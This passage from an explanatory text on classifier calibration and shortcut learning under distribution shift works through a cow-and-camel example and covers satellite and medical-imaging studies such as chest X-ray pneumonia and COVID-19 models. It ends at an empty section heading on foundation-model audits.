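Suppose a model is trained at a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease and moves to one where 1% do. An output of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11, so the corrected odds are 4/11, a probability of about 27%. The correction changes the prediction from "disease" to "no disease", which temperature scaling could not do.

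With more than two categories, the user multiplies each probability by the category's new base rate, divides by its old one, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Roitman (2026) calls this label prior correction in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. If nobody knows the new base rates, the Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker method can estimate them from unlabelled cases. It corrects the model's outputs using a guess at the rates, averages the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeats.

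The correction is exact only if the original probabilities were accurate. If the model was overconfident and its 80% answers were right only 70% of the time, the correct figure at the second clinic is about 18%, not 27%. The formula also fails if the disease looks different at the second clinic, as it might under a wider screening policy.

### What happened to damaged images in 2019

No such formula exists for a blurred photograph or a new scanner, so researchers have to measure the effect. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison. They trained networks on ordinary images and damaged the test images in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input values at random.

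One method they compared, the deep ensemble, trains several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. If one copy gives "cat" 95% and another gives "dog" 95%, the average for each is about 50%. The copies mostly agree on familiar images because training fits them all to the same examples, but nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones. Dropout, as used here, similarly averages many runs of a single network, with random parts switched off in each run.

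These are the median values of ECE across the damaged versions of each dataset:

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Ad clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling helped on images, but less as the damage increased. On the ad data it made calibration worse than no correction. Ensembles did best overall on images, and their advantage was largest when the damage was severe. In the worst quarter of the ImageNet conditions, ECE was at least 0.129 with temperature scaling and at least 0.053 with an ensemble. Doubling the width of a single network did not bring a similar improvement, so the benefit does not come simply from having more weights. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but that still requires training and running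 five networks instead of one.

For every method, calibration got worse as the damage increased. Ovadia and colleagues' hardest test used bacterial DNA. They trained classifiers on 10 groups of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 groups absent from the training data. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

### Satellite images in 2026

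Modern classifiers are usually built on a large pretrained model, which might handle changed inputs better. In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested this on satellite and aerial images with 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline without any learning. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a small linear classifier on top of it, a common method that takes little compute.

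They then simulated three kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity: clouds with their shadows, sensor noise, and blur from the satellite's motion. Accuracy in the table is the average across all 16 encoders and four datasets.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, ordinary-photo encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Blur, grade 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
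| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. Under grade 3 cloud, two-thirds of the answers were wrong, although the figures imply an average confidence of up to about 70%. Even grade 1 cloud, which covers only about a fifth of the image, raised ECE to 0.12 for the satellite encoders and 0.09 for the others.

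Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration on damaged ones. Swin-Tiny, an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of all 16 encoders on clean images, at 0.064, and the lowest under grade 3 cloud, at 0.09. The ECE of TerraMind, a satellite encoder, rose from 0.027 on clean images to 0.51 under the same cloud. Someone choosing between the two by their ECE on clean images would have picked TerraMind, which was much worse calibrated under cloud.

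Surprisingly, the satellite encoders did worse on satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues found that damaging an image changes these encoders' outputs less than those of other encoders, even though they lose just as much of the information the task needs. The classifier on top then gets an input that still looks normal and gives a confident answer. This is closer to the overlap Pearce and colleagues described than to the growing logits in Hein and colleagues' theorem. But the link between stable outputs and overconfidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, changed little under damage yet was the least overconfident of all. The satellite encoders also differ from the others in size, design and training method, so the type of pretraining images may not be the reason they did worse.

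### Three attempts to restore calibration

Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images for each dataset, because a user would rarely have labeled damaged images in advance. Under grade 3 cloud, the scaling barely changed ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others.

Their ensemble helped some encoders and not others. It lowered ECE by 0.18 for OLMo-Base under the heaviest cloud, but raised it by 0.03 for Prithvi. This was a much weaker kind of ensemble than the one from 2019, because its five linear classifiers shared a single encoder and all received the same output from it. If that output hardly changes when clouds cover the image, the five classifiers are unlikely to disagree. The result does not show that an ensemble of five complete networks would fail.

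The third method replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible functions from the encoder's numbers to the answer. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the images are cloudy. A first version based on distances between examples gave unstable results for several encoders, so the researchers used a linear version instead. The theoretical advantage of distance-based methods may be hard to obtain in practice.

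### Does abstention help?

Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or another system. Lehmann and colleagues had each model abstain on the 10% of images where it was least confident, then measured accuracy on the rest. Abstention raised accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the damage got worse, and for a few encoders accuracy became slightly lower than without abstention.

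Part of that decline is arithmetic. If only 15% of answers are right, removing 10% of the images can raise accuracy to 16.7% at most, even if every removed answer was wrong. A second measure avoids the fixed 10% cutoff by comparing the model's confidence ranking with a perfect one, in which every right answer comes above every wrong one. A perfect ranking scores zero. The average score rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under grade 3 cloud and 0.201 under grade 5.

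At those average accuracies, a random ranking would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. The models' rankings were much closer to perfect than to random on clean images, about halfway between under grade 3 cloud, and closer to random under grade 5. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that under such damage, confidence is no longer a reliable guide to when a model should abstain. That seems right, although confidence still carries some information under moderate cloud.

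A fixed threshold would probably work worse than these rankings suggest, because confidence stays high when accuracy falls. Across all types and grades of damage, at least one image in ten got a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence. If a user sent only the answers below 90% confidence to a person, none of these errors would reach that person. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the encoder's internal numbers instead of the final confidence, but did not test this.

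### Simulated damage and real shifts

Simulated damage has a big advantage for research because the right answer stays known and only one thing changes at a time. But the researchers choose the severity, so an ECE of 0.40 under grade 3 cloud can't be used to predict the error of a real satellite service without knowing how often its images are that cloudy. The same grade also represents different physical conditions in different datasets, since Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the clouds and the noise to each type of sensor.

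Real changes in inputs may be less drastic. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark that tested satellite models on regions, sensors and time periods left out of training. Performance fell by roughly 15% to 20%, far less than under grade 3 cloud. EarthShift did not measure calibration, so whether confidence fell along with accuracy is unknown.

Real changes can be worse in other ways. Simulated clouds only hide part of the image, while a real change can also affect how common each category is, how people label it, or which features go with it. In a new region, for example, a roof colour that used to indicate factories may be typical of houses. A model that relies on roof colour will then confidently give the wrong answer, even if the photographs are sharp.

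## How does a learned correlation turn into a confident error?

The best-known cue of this kind is the grass behind a cow. The classifiers in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) recognized cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. A small calculation with cows and camels shows why classifiers make such errors with high confidence. Even the best possible predictor would make them, so they can occur when nothing has gone wrong in training.

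### The best predictor for cows and camels

Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the training photographs, and a model can use two cues to tell them apart. The animal's shape indicates the right animal 75% of the time, perhaps because the photographs are blurry. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, does so 95% of the time. The cues are independent given the animal, so a cow with an unclear shape is no more likely than any other cow to be standing on sand.

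Bayes' rule combines the cues by multiplying odds. The odds of "cow" start at 1 because the animals are equally common. A cow-like shape multiplies them by 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, a camel-like shape divides them by 3, and grass multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. That gives two cases on grass:

- cow-like shape: odds of 3 × 19 = 57, or a 98.3% chance of a cow
- camel-like shape: odds of 19 ÷ 3 = 6.3, or an 86.4% chance of a cow

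Sand gives the same figures for camels. The best predictor therefore always chooses the animal associated with the background, and the shape only changes its confidence. It is right 95% of the time. The two cues agree in 72.5% of the photographs, so its average confidence is also 0.725 × 98.3% + 0.275 × 86.4% = 95%. Each of the two confidence levels also matches the predictor's accuracy at that level, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

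Now someone uses the same model in two other environments. In a zoo, cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass or sand. In the other environment, the usual backgrounds are swapped, with 95% of cows on sand and 95% of camels on grass.

| Environment | Cues agree | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 72.5% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Background carries no information | 50% | 92% | 50% | 0.42 |
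| Background reversed | 27.5% | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |

Accuracy falls by 90 percentage points, while confidence falls by about five. Perfect calibration in the first environment doesn't keep the classifier calibrated in the others. Fitting temperature scaling on more photographs from the training environment wouldn't help either, because the classifier is already calibrated there.

The individual photographs are also familiar. The model saw many camels on grass in training, about one photograph in forty, so a method that looks for strange inputs would not flag them. Only the mix has changed, with the cues disagreeing in 72.5% of the reversed photographs, up from 27.5%. Someone who monitored a few hundred photographs together could notice the change, but could not tell from it which answers are wrong.

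*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) contains a real experiment, Colored MNIST, with much the same structure. The task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the researchers coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. In the test images, they reversed the link between colour and label. An ideal model that ignored colour would be 75% accurate in both training and testing, like a model that used only shape in the cow example.

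### More photographs of the same kind

With few photographs, a model can estimate the factors 3 and 19 only roughly. A million more from the same pastures and deserts would make the estimates more precise, and the model would settle on 98.3% and 86.4%, the same figures that don't hold at the zoo. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states this as part of a theorem: standard training on one environment converges to the best predictor for that environment, which uses any spurious correlations found there. The theorem's other half, that causal features solve the problem, is less convincing. Its proof counts every feature with a stable link to the label as causal, but a cow's shape has such a link because it results from the animal being a cow, not because it makes the animal one.

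Training on photographs from a different environment can change which cue the predictor follows. Suppose half the training photographs come from the zoo. The background is then right 72.5% of the time overall, so its factor drops from 19 to 2.6, just below the 3 for shape. The best predictor now follows the shape whenever the cues disagree, and it is right 75% of the time in all three environments. Its average confidence is 79% on the original photographs, 71% at the zoo and 63% where the background is reversed, which is still far from a perfect match for its accuracy but much closer than before. However, its accuracy in the original environment falls by 20 points.

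Large datasets do not necessarily contain this kind of variety. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that systematic biases persist even in datasets that are orders of magnitude larger. If people mostly photograph cows on grass, a larger collection will still mostly show cows on grass.

### Why networks settle for the easy cue

The background outweighs the other cue in the calculation because it is more accurate. Neural networks can also rely more on a cue because it is simpler, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this tendency using artificial data with controlled features. It measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two categories. The simple feature needs only one threshold, with high values in one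 category and low values in the other. In the complex features, the categories alternate across five or seven bands of values.

When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Shah and colleagues checked this by shuffling the complex features among the test examples, so that those features were unrelated to the label. The networks' answers did not change, and their logits barely changed, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one from the data.

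In another test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, and each complex feature predicted it 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple one and classified about 95% of new examples correctly, when they could have classified all of them correctly. They had fitted at least 98% of their training examples, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning the better rule.

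The results were similar for images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

A feature that the network ignores cannot lower its confidence. In the cow example, the best predictor's confidence drops from 98.3% to 86.4% when the shape contradicts the background. A network that used only the background would give 95% in both cases. It would still give 95% where the background is reversed and 95% of its answers are wrong. Training does little to favor learning the shape as well, because using both cues only reduces the average log loss from 0.199 to 0.173 per photograph. Using the background alone already reduces it to 0.199 from 0.693, the loss from always answering 50%.

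Simplicity bias also limits how much ensembles can help. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, ensembles, like single networks, failed to use the complex features. If every network in an ensemble relies on grass to identify cows, they will all classify a camel on grass as a cow.

It is less clear how far this applies to real photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a good general definition of a feature. The paper defines one and rigorously establishes the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much smaller than the networks used in practice.

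### Shortcuts that pass the test

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. Their simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

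In the cow example, the background was more accurate than the shape, so a model had to use the background to get the best score. With the stars and moons, a network that looked at shape would have scored just as well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good test scores. The paper argues that the training data often contain too little information to tell the right rule from a shortcut, so the choice among the equally good models is arbitrary.

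One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the length of the illness in days. Early case counts determine only that difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Both cases fit the early data equally well, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

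Deep networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little or nothing to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have helped.

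Models that perform alike in testing can also differ in calibration on new data. The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of the fine-tuning. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth, though the sample from that camera was small, at 287 images. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could have received either version, and the developer's tests would not have shown the difference.

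These findings seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks consistently relied on the same feature. A plausible explanation is that this feature was far simpler than the others in their data. When several features are about equally easy to learn, the one a network uses may depend on chance. An ensemble would then be more useful, because its members would sometimes make different predictions.

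### Average and worst-group accuracy

A classifier that relies on the background can get many images in a small group wrong without its average accuracy falling much. To measure this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The combinations of bird and background make four groups, the smallest of which is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

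They also divided two existing datasets into groups, and fine-tuned a standard pretrained network on each of the three:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Sex | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Words like "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

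In the cow example, the best predictor gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The Waterbirds network got 60% of its worst group right, so it must have learned something about the birds themselves. Its bias was much milder than the one Shah and colleagues found in artificial data.

The network classified every training image in all four groups correctly. It did poorly on the worst group only when tested on new photographs, which suggests that it had memorized many of the 56 exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues did not report confidence, but a network that classifies every training image correctly usually has confidence close to 100%, so many of its errors in the worst group were probably confident.

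Stopping training early made this worse. Average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. A rule that looked only at the background would score about 95% on average and 0% on the worst group, so the network had apparently learned little else by then. Xie and colleagues found that calibration on familiar data is often best early in training, so a developer who stops there for the sake of calibration may get a model that relies more on the background. Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to train on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, which requires knowing the groups in advance.

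### Does the type of network matter?

Two recent sets of experiments rank the main types of image network in opposite orders. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a small white square to every training image, in a different place for each category, then tested the networks on images without it. Accuracy fell sharply for every type, most for vision transformers, which compare patches from all over the image, and least for convolutional networks. All types relied more on the square when training took larger steps.

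*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used textures instead. During early training in one experiment, each handwritten digit had a texture that matched its category. The researchers then tested the networks on digits with the texture of another category. A small convolutional network got 3% right, and a small network built on attention, the mechanism that transformers use, got 48%.

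The type of cue may explain part of the difference. Convolutional networks detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, so texture is an easier cue for them than position. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) added a brightness cue and found that transformers given no information about position relied most on shortcuts. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a classifier for a hospital, where nobody knows in advance what the cue will be.

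The cue's reliability in training had a more consistent effect. Park and colleagues laid textures over photographs from ten categories and trained simple classifiers on the outputs of several networks, including pretrained transformers. When the texture always matched the category in training, the classifiers got 11% of the images with conflicting textures right. A modest share of exceptions made a large difference, as they got 45% right when the texture matched 75% of the time. When it matched only as often as chance, they got 57% right.

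The benefit of good early training did not last. Networks first trained on images with uninformative textures classified 31% of the conflicting images correctly. Their accuracy fell to 5% after one further pass through data with a highly reliable texture, and to zero after 48 passes. Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on scans from one machine could have a similar effect, although deliberately added textures are probably easier to learn than most cues in real scans.

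### When is a correlation spurious?

Cows do stand on grass more often than camels do, but this correlation can still be spurious under the definition used here, a link that changes from one environment to another. Whether it is spurious depends on which environments count. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable environment, so without some limit every correlation would be spurious. Even the shape cue would work badly in a country full of zebu, which are cattle with humps.

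Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without causation, but Bell and Wang found that only 12 of 287 machine learning papers on the subject relied on causal definitions. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious if it fails on new data, in 104 if it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 if it is harmful, and in 53 if a person would not use it, with some papers counted more than once. A pneumonia model that responds to a metal marker on the X-ray arguably relies on a correlation that is spurious by all four criteria, but other correlations are spurious by some definitions and not others. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night do not cause each other, since both depend on the moon, but each helps to predict the other and will continue to do so.

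Recent surveys also define "spurious" differently. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. That fits the cow example badly, because the background predicts the animal 95% of the time. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object to this kind of definition, arguing that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. In their view, whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue when the task is to recognize the bird, but the bird becomes the spurious cue when the task is to recognize the habitat.

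Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations that exist in the world, like waterbirds near water, from those that arise in collecting the data, like a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. More careful collection can remove the signature but not the correlation between waterbirds and water.

A shortcut can even keep working well when conditions change. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* examined networks that recognize some categories mainly from a few spatial frequencies, which are patterns that repeat at a certain scale.

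 The networks in this 2025 paper generally did better on those categories than on the others, even when the images were corrupted.

For confidence, a definition in terms of environments seems the most useful, because people can check it by listing the places where a model will be used and measuring how often the cue is right in each. In the cow example, the model is right exactly as often as the background is, so using the background beats using the shape alone wherever the background is right more than 75% of the time. Suppose the background is right 80% of the time in a new region. It is still worth using there, but the model's average confidence is 94%, which implies that about 6% of its answers are wrong, when 20% actually are.

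## How do researchers find out which cues a model uses?

The cow example has only two cues, so it is easy to count how often the background is right. Nobody has a list of the cues for a real classifier. The network used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) has 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, and inspecting them does not reveal whether it responds to a patient's lungs or to the hospital's scanner. Researchers have to infer this from how the outputs change across different hospitals, patients or images.

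Most of these studies report the AUC (called AUROC above), which here measures how well a model ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A study that reports only the AUC therefore gives no information about the model's confidence.

### Testing at another hospital

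Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained models on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and tested them on new patients. Indiana supplied no training data. These are the AUCs:

| Training data | Tested at NIH (22,062 images) | Tested at Mount Sinai (8,388) | Tested in Indiana (3,807) |
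|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

In the paper's main comparison, the model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 in Indiana. The move to a new hospital doesn't explain the gap, because the model did no better at either training hospital alone, as the last row shows. The pooled figure is high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

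Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. The result doesn't establish whether a pneumonia model uses this available information.

To test that, they built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue. The size of the fall is less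 certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues also checked calibration. The slope of a calibration plot should be 1, but it was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH. Large differences in predicted probability there corresponded to tiny differences in how often patients had pneumonia. Label shift could explain this even if the model used no shortcut, because pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH.

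*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, developers often took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and all their other X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues copied this method with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from journal figures, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a dataset that seemed safer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from one region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. When tested on the other dataset, their AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, respectively.

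A drop like this has several possible causes. For example, the positive X-rays from journals may have shown clearer signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test counting only the Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. Simpler networks did no better. Still, a drop does not identify the cue, and it can occur even between groups of patients from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

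A model can also pass the test while using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex in both datasets. If men have the disease more often than women at both sites, a model that uses sex as a cue will appear accurate at both.

### Comparing groups of patients

Researchers can also look for a cue within a single hospital by comparing patients who have the cue with patients who don't. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the collapsed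 lungs had one.

The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, the ones who most needed a diagnosis. Its positive answers were right 90% of the time for cases with a drain and 60% for cases without. The paper does not report confidence scores, so it is unclear whether they were also lower for cases without a drain.

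This comparison can't prove that the model relies on drains. Small untreated collapses are harder to see, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gap could exist even if the model didn't use the drains. The gap also isn't inevitable. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), who included Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial model in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* and found no clinically significant drop in performance in any subgroup.

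The method also depends on someone noticing the right group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate this step by clustering images by the network's internal numbers. Among the collapsed-lung cases, drains appeared in 17% of those in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, so the clustering would have pointed to the problem. On a set of bone X-rays, however, it did not separate the groups that mattered.

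### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its influence on the model's score. DeGrave and colleagues used a version called Expected Gradients. It blends a comparison image gradually into the patient's X-ray, measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel along the way, and averages over many comparison images:

importance of a pixel = average of (its value − its value in the comparison image) × (sensitivity of the score to that pixel)

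Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to look for COVID-19.

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), a review of shortcut learning, warns that such maps are sensitive to their settings and can hide a shortcut. This is partly because a map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the model responds to there. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the model detects pneumonia, or that it detects a particular hospital's image processing, traces of which Zech and colleagues found in most parts of the image.

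DeGrave and colleagues chose their method partly because it is mathematically guaranteed to give importance to the pixels that matter and none to the rest. But the guarantee doesn't cover a reader's guess about why a pixel matters. Looking at too few maps can also mislead readers. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many.

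Maps are still useful for suggesting cues to test. DeGrave and colleagues found more candidate cues by training a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the side markers and the image borders.

### Editing the input

Editing gives stronger evidence because it compares two versions of the same image. Patients at two hospitals differ in many ways, as do patients with and without a drain. If a researcher changes only the side marker and the model's score changes, the marker must be the cause. An attribution map is more like an edit than a patient comparison is, but it adds up the effects of tiny changes to single pixels, and the total may differ from the effect of replacing the whole marker.

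DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images. They report log odds, which convert to these probabilities of COVID-19:

| X-ray | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Marker from the positive image | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
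| Positive | Marker from the negative image | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative | Shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

The first edit raised the probability from one in a million to almost 50%, though the lungs had not changed. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score as much as the marker did, so disturbing the image does not by itself explain the effect. None of the three edits moved the probability across 50%, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have shown no change. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) likewise examine scores as well as error rates when auditing voice recognition systems.

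Researchers can also change the scene before taking the picture, instead of editing the picture afterward. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The ink raised the melanoma scores and increased false alarms among the 107 benign moles from 17 to 58. The study measured scores and accuracy, but not calibration.

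When Winkler and colleagues cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink, only 3 false alarms remained, fewer than in the photographs that never had any ink. Cropping must therefore have changed something else that affected the classifier, perhaps the amount of surrounding skin, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the ink.

If removing a cue from an image does not change a model's score, the model may still use that cue, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence than a changed one. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a high score if it has either a certain marker or a certain border. If an image has both, removing one does not change the score because the other is still there, even though the model relies entirely on these two cues. Researchers can also only use edits to test cues that somebody has already thought of.

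### Removing the relevant region

Researchers who don't know which cue to suspect can remove the part of the image that a doctor would examine. If the model still does well, it must be using something else. *Mask of truth* (2024) applied this test to chest X-rays, blacking out either the lungs or everything except the lungs. It did the same with the optic disc in photographs of the eye. Chest models trained on whole images had higher AUCs on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

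The outline of a mask that follows the edge of the lungs still shows their shape, which an enlarged heart changes, so the researchers also tried larger masks. Blacking out part of an image also makes it unlike anything in training, and Pathak and colleagues warn that the model may be reacting to the blacked-out area itself rather than to the loss of what was covered.

A model that uses pixels outside the diseased area is not necessarily taking a shortcut, because those pixels can contain legitimate information. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, tested two training methods that push a model to rely only on the part of an X-ray where the lung has collapsed. They measured performance only by AUC. On four sets of images from other hospitals or older patients, one method averaged 1.5 points (out of 100) below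 standard training and the other averaged 6.9 points below. The methods did better when they allowed the model to use the whole outer part of the lungs, which radiologists also examine. With that change and more training data, they beat standard training by an average of 1.35 points.

### Audits of foundation models

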